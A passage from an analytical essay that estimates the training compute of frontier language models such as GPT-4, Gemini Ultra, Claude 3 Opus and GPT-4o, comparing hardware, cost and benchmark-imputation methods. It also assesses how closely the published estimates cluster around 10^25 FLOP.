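57,344 × (275 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

a month. With 77,000 chips the monthly total is 2.2 × 10^25. A month of training on either number of chips would therefore have matched GPT-4 or come close to it.

The choice of chip count changes the estimate by about a third. The training time matters much more, since plausible guesses range from one to six months. *Google DeepMind Gemini* (Thompson, 2026) collects and dates the public remarks that are the best evidence of how long training took. On 10 May 2023, Google's chief executive wrote that Gemini was "still in training". In September, the press reported that a group of outside testers was using an early version. On 3 November, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described it as "still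 in sort of training or fine-tuning". Google announced the models on 6 December.

Almost six months passed between the May and November remarks. But "Gemini" could mean any model in the family, including a smaller one or an early version, and by November only fine-tuning may have remained. The main run may also have finished earlier, since *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) reported in late August that Google had already begun training the next iteration of Gemini. If Google had started the Ultra run by May and finished it between late August and September, the run took roughly four months or slightly longer. None of the remarks names Ultra, though, so a shorter run later in the summer is also possible.

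Google's report contains a weaker hint. Google wrote that pretraining Gemini Pro took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources. This suggests that Ultra trained for longer, but it could also mean that it used more chips.

### Why the totals for Gemini range from 5 to 9 × 10^25

The table shows how long the run would have had to last to reach each published estimate, at 40 per cent utilisation.

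| Estimate (FLOP) | Source | Months with 57,344 chips | Months with 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, current list | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 × 10^25 | Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 × 10^25 | Vladimir Nesov | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, February 2024 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The February 2024 figure still appears in the background notes to a Metaculus forecasting question. Epoch AI now lists 5.0 × 10^25, which it says combines known hardware details with imputation from benchmark scores. Its published calculation gives about 6 × 10^25 from the hardware alone, so the benchmark scores must have lowered the final figure.

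Nesov, who had been using 10^26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, found a discrepancy in the calculation behind the hardware estimate. The notes gave a training time of three to six months, but the code used one to six. Changing the code to three to six months raised the estimate from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also thought the assumed utilisation of 40 to 60 per cent was too high.

Most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates for Gemini could come from whether a one-month run was possible. The geometric mean of the two chip counts is about 66,000 chips, and the geometric mean of 40 and 60 per cent is about 49 per cent. With those values, a range of one to six months has a geometric mean of 2.4 months, which gives 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A range of three to six months has a geometric mean of 4.2 months, which gives 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These totals are very close to the two results that Nesov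 reported.

Nesov's own figure also depends on SemiAnalysis's, so the two are not independent estimates. A chart in Patel and Nishball's 2024 article put Gemini Ultra at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to a run of about four months on 14 pods. Nesov then calculated that 77,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the same four months, and settled on 8 × 10^25. The SemiAnalysis chart also put Llama 3.1 405B at about 5 × 10^25 before its release, and Meta later reported 3.8 × 10^25, so SemiAnalysis's estimates from this time could be about 30 per cent too high.

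In August 2023, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would use five times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of the year, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. By June 2024, they estimated that Gemini Ultra had used only slightly more than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

The least plausible combination is Thompson's estimate that Ultra has 1.5 trillion parameters, all used on every token, and that Google trained it on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that would take 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which even 77,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would have needed a full year to do. Yet the table in *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics*, also from Thompson, lists 57,000 chips running for 100 days, which would have done only 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. The two totals differ by a factor of five, so at least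 one set of numbers must be badly wrong.

Judging by the dates alone, it seems most likely that the run lasted three to five months. It would have used between 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the smaller chip count and 11 × 10^25 FLOP with the larger. Epoch AI's current estimate is at the bottom of that range. Epoch used test scores, which could justify the lower number, but a model's scores also depend on how efficiently its developer used the compute. Patel and Nishball thought Gemini Ultra's architecture was inferior to GPT-4's. If they were right, an estimate based on its scores would understate its training compute.

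### How wrong the figures could be

Epoch AI intends the error band for each of its three confidence labels to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. For "Speculative" entries the exact factor is 31, or about one and a half powers of ten. Epoch AI marks these entries with a question mark in its public list to warn readers against treating them as precise.

The organisation's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the speculative category, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, a margin of a factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's compute between 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice that of GPT-3, and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times what the reported cluster could have done at full speed.

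The band is so wide because it allows for the possibility that the reports are false. Epoch AI treats utilisation as a small source of error and would label an estimate "Confident" if utilisation were the only unknown. Accepting the reported number of A100s and days of training therefore moves GPT-4 from the widest band to the narrowest. The label also reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so it can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

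In its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calls the estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "low-precision". That list uses "speculative" mainly for models such as OpenAI's o1, for which it gives no number. Epoch therefore describes the same GPT-4 estimate differently in two places.

Cottier and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, used a narrower margin for chip-hours in their cost calculations, a factor of three either way. At 34 per cent utilisation, that margin puts GPT-4's training compute between 0.7 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The low end is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

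For Gemini Ultra, the same utilisation assumptions and a run of three to six months give between 3.7 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP across the two chip counts. The top of this range is more than four times the bottom, compared with just over twice for GPT-4. On 14 pods at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have used less than 10^25 FLOP only if it lasted less than about 18 days, which is hard to reconcile with Google's remarks during 2023. Gemini Ultra therefore almost certainly used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it may have used more than 10^26, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

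Newer evidence has changed neither figure. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) shows that Epoch AI was still using a run of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 in December 2025. The June 2026 survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* puts GPT-4-class training at around 10^25 FLOP and notes that the developers do not confirm this figure.

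No figure for GPT-4's training compute appears to have come out of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The roughly two weeks of testimony covered the company's history in detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). But the dispute concerned OpenAI's turn to a for-profit structure, and the jury sided with the company after hearing that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

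## How much compute did Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o use?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published no parameter count, token count, chip count or training time for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document for Opus, names Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as the hardware suppliers but doesn't specify the type of chip. Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute from the models' test scores or from remarks about their cost.

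Epoch AI has published estimates for these models and for several close relatives. It calls all of them "low-precision".

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Reported cost |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
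| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely cluster, growth since Mistral Large, test scores |

### From test scores to compute

Models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks, so benchmark imputation estimates a model's training compute from its scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knew.

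The curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a stretched S. Scores stay low while models are too weak for the test, rise as compute grows, and level off near the maximum. A simple version is

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

where C is training compute, log is the logarithm to base 10, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the value of log C at which a model reaches half the ceiling. Once k and m are fixed, the same equation gives compute from a score:

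log C = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln(score ÷ (ceiling − score))

Each benchmark produces its own estimate for a model, and Epoch AI takes the median.

The curve flattens near the top, so easy tests are nearly useless for estimating compute. Suppose the ceiling is 100 per cent and a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 50 to 73 per cent. Going from 50 to 52 per cent then takes 1.2 times as much compute, but going from 95 to 97 per cent takes 3.4 times as much. Opus scored 95.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a few chance errors there could change an estimate a great deal.

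Scores on GPQA Diamond are further below the maximum. It consists of graduate-level science questions that experts from other fields could not answer even with half an hour and a web search. In Epoch AI's own tests, Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 per cent, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51 per cent, and Opus scored 48 per cent, halfway between them. The two Llama models were trained with 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.5 × 10^25, which is very close to Epoch AI's estimate for Opus.

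The match is partly luck. The margin of error on Opus's score is about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in compute on a straight line through the two Llama models. GPQA results varied so much from run to run that Anthropic averaged ten runs and got 50.4 per cent, a score that would double the estimate. The line gives 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 17 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate is almost five times Epoch AI's figure, so a median over many tests is much safer than any single test.

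### How well the method recovers known totals

Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it knew, by fitting the curves without them and then estimating their compute as if it were secret. For the last three rows of the table, it left out all the Llama 3 models together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
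| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3, 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An average error would put Opus between 0.7 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an error of a factor of 5 would put it between 0.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The test therefore can't show whether Opus passed the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

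Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the test above 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates for it were fairly good, but they differ by a factor of 1.8 depending on which other models were used to fit the curve. The error for the 70-billion-parameter Llama is more worrying. Its estimate was 2.0 × 10^25, higher than those for Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its true total was well under 10^25. All the models in the test came from developers that publish their methods, and nobody can run the same check on models from developers that don't.

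Epoch AI's labels allow for much more error than the test found. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from its database, marks the entries for Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "Speculative", which allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Epoch AI also tells researchers to leave imputed figures out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because including them would be circular. The same circularity matters for claims that the models cluster.

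### Why equal scores can hide unequal compute

Imputation assumes that a developer turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the developers of the models on the curve. If the developer had better data or a better model design, the method overestimates its compute. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with only 21 billion active parameters. It scored 42 per cent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, while GPT-4 scored 33 per cent with about twenty times the compute.

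To reduce this problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It expected models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than Llama 3, so a curve that included older, less efficient models would have overestimated their compute. But nobody outside the companies knows how much more efficient these models were.

Methods also improve quickly. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by about a factor of four a year. At that pace, a developer in November 2023 would have needed about two and a half times as much compute as one in July 2024 to reach the same performance. The original estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo could be about right if OpenAI was most of a year ahead of Meta,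 but if it had no lead, the true total could be over 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, so imputation would have overestimated its compute.

An imputed compute figure also depends on which version of the model was tested, because scores can change after release. Epoch AI measured 45 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58 per cent for the September version. On the line through the two Llama models, that gain would imply almost fifty times as much compute. Google can't have done that much extra pretraining under the same model name, so better post-training or other changes must account for most of the gain.

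The fourth source of error usually makes estimates too low. A developer that expects heavy use may train a small model for longer than would be ideal for performance alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. In July 2024, Vladimir Nesov gave the example of a model with a third of the active parameters and nine times the training tokens, which performs about as well but takes three times as much compute (6 × parameters × tokens). He noted that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $15 to $20 per million output tokens, compared with $75 to $120 for Opus, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the original GPT-4. The lower prices suggest smaller models, although they may also reflect better hardware or lower profit margins. Meta also trained its smaller Llama models for a long time, so the curves already include some of this effect.

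### From a budget to FLOP

A statement about cost offers a way to estimate compute without test scores. Dividing the budget by the rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

training compute = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

At $2 per H100-hour, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million.

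Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, the February 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that training it cost less than €20 million. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, suggested on X that Mistral might have rented H100s from the French cloud provider Scaleway at €1.90 an hour. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent utilisation:

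(20,000,000 ÷ 1.90) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.30 = 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP

The calculation treats "less than €20 million" as €20 million. If Mistral spent under €17.8 million, the same assumptions give less than 10^25 FLOP. At €20 million, 40 per cent utilisation would raise the total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Mostaque guessed both the supplier and the price.

The parameter count of Mistral Large 2, one of the inputs to the more reliable method, is publicly known to be 123 billion. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 29 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the total would be only 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate therefore depends on Mistral having used unusually many tokens for a model of this size, which it may well have done.

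### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and "a few $10M's"

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's to train", but wouldn't give an exact number. He said it was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, or roughly in the first four months of 2024. He also denied a rumour that a larger or more expensive model had been involved, so we shouldn't need to add compute from a "parent" model.

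The table converts this remark into FLOP under different assumptions, all for H100s.

| Budget | Price per H100-hour | Number format | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $4 | 16-bit | 30% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $40 million | $2 | 16-bit | 40% | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| $40 million | $2 | FP8 | 35% | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | $2 | FP8 | 35% | 10 × 10^25 |

The result could be from about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Price is probably the easiest of these assumptions to narrow down. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024 used $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, so $4 is on the high side. Anthropic has not disclosed which number format it used. That it used H100s is also an assumption, since Google Cloud rents out Google's own chips too.

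It is also unclear what Amodei counted as cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs in two ways, from cloud rental prices and by spreading the hardware's purchase price over its useful life. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. They expected rental prices to overstate what frontier developers pay, because most own their chips or have private agreements. Anthropic used cloud companies for the Claude 3 models, so a rental price is a reasonable starting point, but if Anthropic got a large discount, the same money would have bought more compute.

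Epoch AI's estimate from test scores, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls near the middle of this range. Nesov's estimate from the cost was 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different evidence, but the cost range is wide enough to include almost any of the estimates in the first table. When Anthropic described the cost of the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nearly the same words, Epoch AI gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP.

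Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* implies a rough upper limit on that model's training compute. At the time, Anthropic repeated its full set of safety evaluations when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully evaluated, which was Opus. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the threshold, so if Opus used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Sonnet should have used less than 6.4 × 10^25, and less still if Anthropic's methods had improved in between. The limit depends on the figure for Opus, and Sonnet could have exceeded it if Anthropic measured effective compute by performance and trained Sonnet for longer than was ideal for its size.

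### The sparse peak rate

It is also easy to double the answer in a cost calculation by using the wrong peak rate for the H100. Nvidia's specifications give the rate with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because some of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Large training runs do not normally use this mode, so the rate without it, called the dense rate, applies to them. With 16-bit numbers, the dense rate is about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, half the sparse rate of nearly 2,000 × 10^12.

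Nesov made this mistake in the July 2024 post when converting a $100 million training budget into FLOP. At $2 an hour, that buys 50 million H100-hours. With 30 per cent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, those hours yield 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the dense rate and 10.7 × 10^25 at the sparse rate. Nesov used slightly different round numbers and got 9 × 10^25. He noted that SemiAnalysis had given a peak rate half as high and suggested that a footnote about sparsity might explain the difference. A correction on 20 July confirmed that he should have used the dense rates.

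For a model near 10^25 FLOP, this error could make it appear to be on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Any estimate that gives an H100 a peak rate of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or 4 × 10^15 with FP8, is using the sparse figure.

### GPT-4o

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores alone. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead used a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, intended to span the 10th to 90th percentiles. The 3.8 × 10^25 estimate is towards the top of that range, which has a midpoint of 2.2 × 10^25 on a logarithmic scale.

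OpenAI described GPT-4o as a new model trained "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", so it wasn't simply a further-trained version of GPT-4. Text benchmarks are therefore a less complete guide to its training compute. Training it to understand and produce speech may have used compute that added little to its science or mathematics scores, in which case the estimate would be too low.

Nesov estimated a much higher figure from hardware. OpenAI appeared to be using three buildings in Goodyear, Arizona, with about 100,000 H100s in all. Nesov assumed that OpenAI had one of them, with about 32,000 chips, when it trained GPT-4o in late 2023 and early 2024. Running those chips for three months at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers would give 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the top of Epoch AI's range. That is what such a cluster could have done, but no public evidence establishes that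 it was ready in time or that OpenAI used all of it for GPT-4o.

GPT-4 Turbo's training compute is even harder to estimate. Its estimate is almost the same as GPT-4's, 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP against 2.1 × 10^25, but the first is based on scores and the second on hardware. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and Epoch AI notes in its database only that it may be smaller than GPT-4 or use fewer of its parameters on each token.

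### Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with Ultra

Google's one direct comparison is in its February 2024 announcement, *Our next-generation model*, where Pichai and Hassabis described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mid-size mixture-of-experts model of comparable quality to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, "while using less compute". This could refer to training the model, running it, or both. Hassabis added that the new design was more efficient "to train and serve", so the comparison probably includes training.

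If so, Ultra's total is an upper limit for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that Ultra used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, though the evidence about its chips and training dates is also consistent with about twice that. The estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro is well below both figures, but an estimate of 4 × 10^25 would also be below them.

The comparison also tests imputation. In Anthropic's table of results for Claude 3, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.9 per cent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, they scored 83.6 and 84.0 per cent. Since their scores were so similar, curves that give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 1.5 Pro should give roughly the same for Ultra. Yet Epoch AI calculated about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for Ultra from the hardware used to train it. Imputation would probably have underestimated Ultra's compute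 by a factor of three or four, which is unsurprising for an older model with a less efficient design. Imputed estimates for Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which date from around the same time, could be too low for the same reason.

### Is Claude 3 Opus known to be similar to GPT-4?

Epoch AI's list describes Opus as "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4" but gives no source. In its database, Epoch AI says only that its figure for Opus comes from benchmark scores. Anthropic's document on the Claude 3 models doesn't compare Opus's training compute with GPT-4's.

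Anthropic's closest public statement to a compute figure for Opus is a rough training cost for leading models in general. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein after the release of Opus, Amodei said that "today's models" cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. For comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

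On H100s, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $23 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, or about $61 million at $4 and 30 per cent. Amodei's range starts at about $33 million, so that figure is compatible with it only if Anthropic paid a fairly high hourly price or had lower utilisation. Older chips, which Anthropic may have used, would also have delivered less computation per dollar. If Opus cost $100 million and Anthropic paid $2 per H100-hour, the total at 40 per cent utilisation would be 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for GPT-4.

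The test scores do not establish the similarity either. Opus and GPT-4 scored almost the same on older tests, with 86.8 and 86.4 per cent on MMLU and 95.4 and 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But Opus scored much higher on GPQA Diamond (50.4 per cent against 35.7) and on the programming test HumanEval (84.9 against 67.0). Epoch AI still estimates that Opus used slightly less compute than GPT-4, because it compares Opus with the more efficient models of 2024.

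Someone at Epoch AI may have had private information, or the note may record a common belief. On the public evidence, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable guess for Claude 3 Opus, but a total two or three times as high would fit Amodei's remark about cost at least as well.

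## How closely did the estimates bunch, and how much of the bunching is real?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives figures for 18 language models released in 2023 and 2024, and all 18 lie between 1.0 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower limit comes from the list, which starts at 10^25, but the list has no upper cutoff. Developers had been increasing training compute four- or fivefold a year, and at that rate one of them would have released a model of 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024.

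### The 18 estimates

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Basis | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | Reported hardware and running time | Low |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 | Company statement | High |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 | Test scores | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | Reported hardware, test scores | Low |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 | Parameters and dataset size | High |
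| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 | Test scores | Low |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 | Reported cost | Low |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 | Test scores | Low |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 1.0 | Set equal to Inflection-2 | Low |
| Aramco Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 | Parameters and dataset size | Low |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | Test scores | Low |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 | Parameters and dataset size | High |
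| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 | Test scores | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | Parameters and dataset size | High |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 | Likely cluster, growth since Mistral Large, test scores | Low |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 | Hardware, training time, company statements | High |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 | Test scores | Low |
| Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 | Parameters and dataset size | High |

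Aramco Metabrain is from the Saudi oil company, and GLM-4-Plus is Zhipu AI's successor to GLM-4. The list also includes OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, but without a compute estimate.

The 18 estimates are not all independent. Inflection-2.5 has the same figure as Inflection-2 because Epoch AI assumed that the newer and better model took at least as much compute. The figure for Mistral Large 2 depends partly on the one for Mistral Large. Six estimates come from the same curves relating test scores to compute, so an error in the curves would shift all six together.

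### The size of the spread

Training compute varies by multiples, so the suitable average is the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms. With each estimate in units of 10^25 FLOP, the 18 base-10 logarithms add up to 5.66:

5.66 ÷ 18 = 0.314, and 10^0.314 = 2.1

The geometric mean is therefore 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4. The squared differences between the logarithms and their mean add up to 0.870, which gives the standard deviation:

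√(0.870 ÷ 17) = 0.226, and 10^0.226 = 1.7

One standard deviation is a factor of 1.7, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Eight of the 18 estimates fall in that band, compared with about 12 if they followed a bell curve. Five lie at the bottom of the range, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other five are at 3.6 × 10^25 or more, so there is no peak in the middle.

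A standard deviation of a factor of 1.7 is also about what models scattered at random across the range would give. Values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP have a standard deviation of log 5 ÷ √12 = 0.202, or a factor of 1.6. The standard deviation therefore adds almost no information beyond the two end points. These models bunch only in the sense that none of them used much less than 10^25 FLOP or much more than 5 × 10^25.

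### Errors larger than the spread

In Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The typical error is a factor of 2.3 when calculated from squared logarithms, like the spread above.

The six estimates made from test scores alone have a standard deviation of only 1.5. Random errors of 2.3 would normally scatter them more widely than that, even if all six models had used the same compute. With so few models, the narrow spread could be luck, but the way the method works is a better explanation.

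Imputation doesn't account for how efficiently each developer used its compute, so it can erase real differences. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and mediocre methods, and another reaches the same score with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and excellent methods. Both models get the same estimate, perhaps 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the true figure for the first and twice the true figure for the second.

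The six models were all competing for the same customers at about the same level of performance, so this probably happened to some extent. If the errors are unrelated to the estimates, the true spread is wider than the spread of the estimates, and the squares of the two standard deviations add:

√(0.18² + 0.36²) = 0.40, and 10^0.40 = 2.5

Here 0.18 is the logarithm of 1.5, the factor by which the estimates vary, and 0.36 is the logarithm of the typical error. The six models' real training compute could therefore have a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.5. Allowing for this error in these six models, and for none in the other twelve, raises the standard deviation for the whole table from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.0.

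That would still put most of the models within a factor of two of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would move some of them out of the table. With errors of this size, there would be more than a 25% chance for each of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro that its training used less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Similar scores from very different compute

Imputation also makes the argument circular, since it assumes that models with similar scores used similar compute. Epoch AI's advice to leave imputed figures out of studies of scores and compute therefore applies here too.

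Models with known compute show how loose the relationship is. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The original GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4o scores 128.8.

| Model | Capabilities index | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 129.1 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 3.8 |
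| Qwen2 72B | 125.3 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 124.6 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 122.6 | 0.63 |

Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches Llama 3.1 405B's score on the index with about a fifth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than both with less than a tenth of Llama's compute. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, trained this mixture-of-experts model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The index has a margin of error of several points, so small differences in score mean little, but the differences in compute are far too large for that error to explain.

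DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and part of its advantage came from improved methods. Some developers may also have trained on text written by stronger models. These explanations don't help anyone infer a model's compute from its score.

In Epoch AI's own test, imputation put both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP. If Alibaba and Meta had disclosed as little as OpenAI, both models would be in the table of 18, near the middle of the supposed cluster. Some models in the table may be there only because imputation overestimated their compute in the same way.

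Only the six high-precision estimates avoid the problem.

| | Models | Geometric mean (10^25 FLOP) | Standard deviation | Range (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 18 | 2.1 | factor of 1.7 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| High precision only | 6 | 2.0 | factor of 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Test scores only | 6 | 2.6 | factor of 1.5 | 1.6 to 3.8 |

The spread barely changes, so imputation alone did not create the narrow range. But with only six models, the true spread is uncertain. If the logarithms of the estimates are normally distributed, the sample is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 3. The three estimates based on the developers' own figures are 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, 1.8 × 10^25 for Nemotron-4 340B and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, and they alone cover most of the range.

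### The cut at 10^25

The high-precision models, like the others, are in the list because their estimates reach 10^25 FLOP. Any list with a minimum has a sharp lower edge. Five of the 18 estimates here are no more than a fifth above the minimum, and nothing suggests that models become rarer just below it.

Several well-known models lie there, including Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI describes the Chinese model Yi-Lightning as just under the line. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP according to Rahman and colleagues, who in April 2024 found no downloadable model trained with more compute. Adding Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon-180B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2 72B to the table raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 2.2 and lowers the geometric mean to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A full count down to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would add more than these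 five models.

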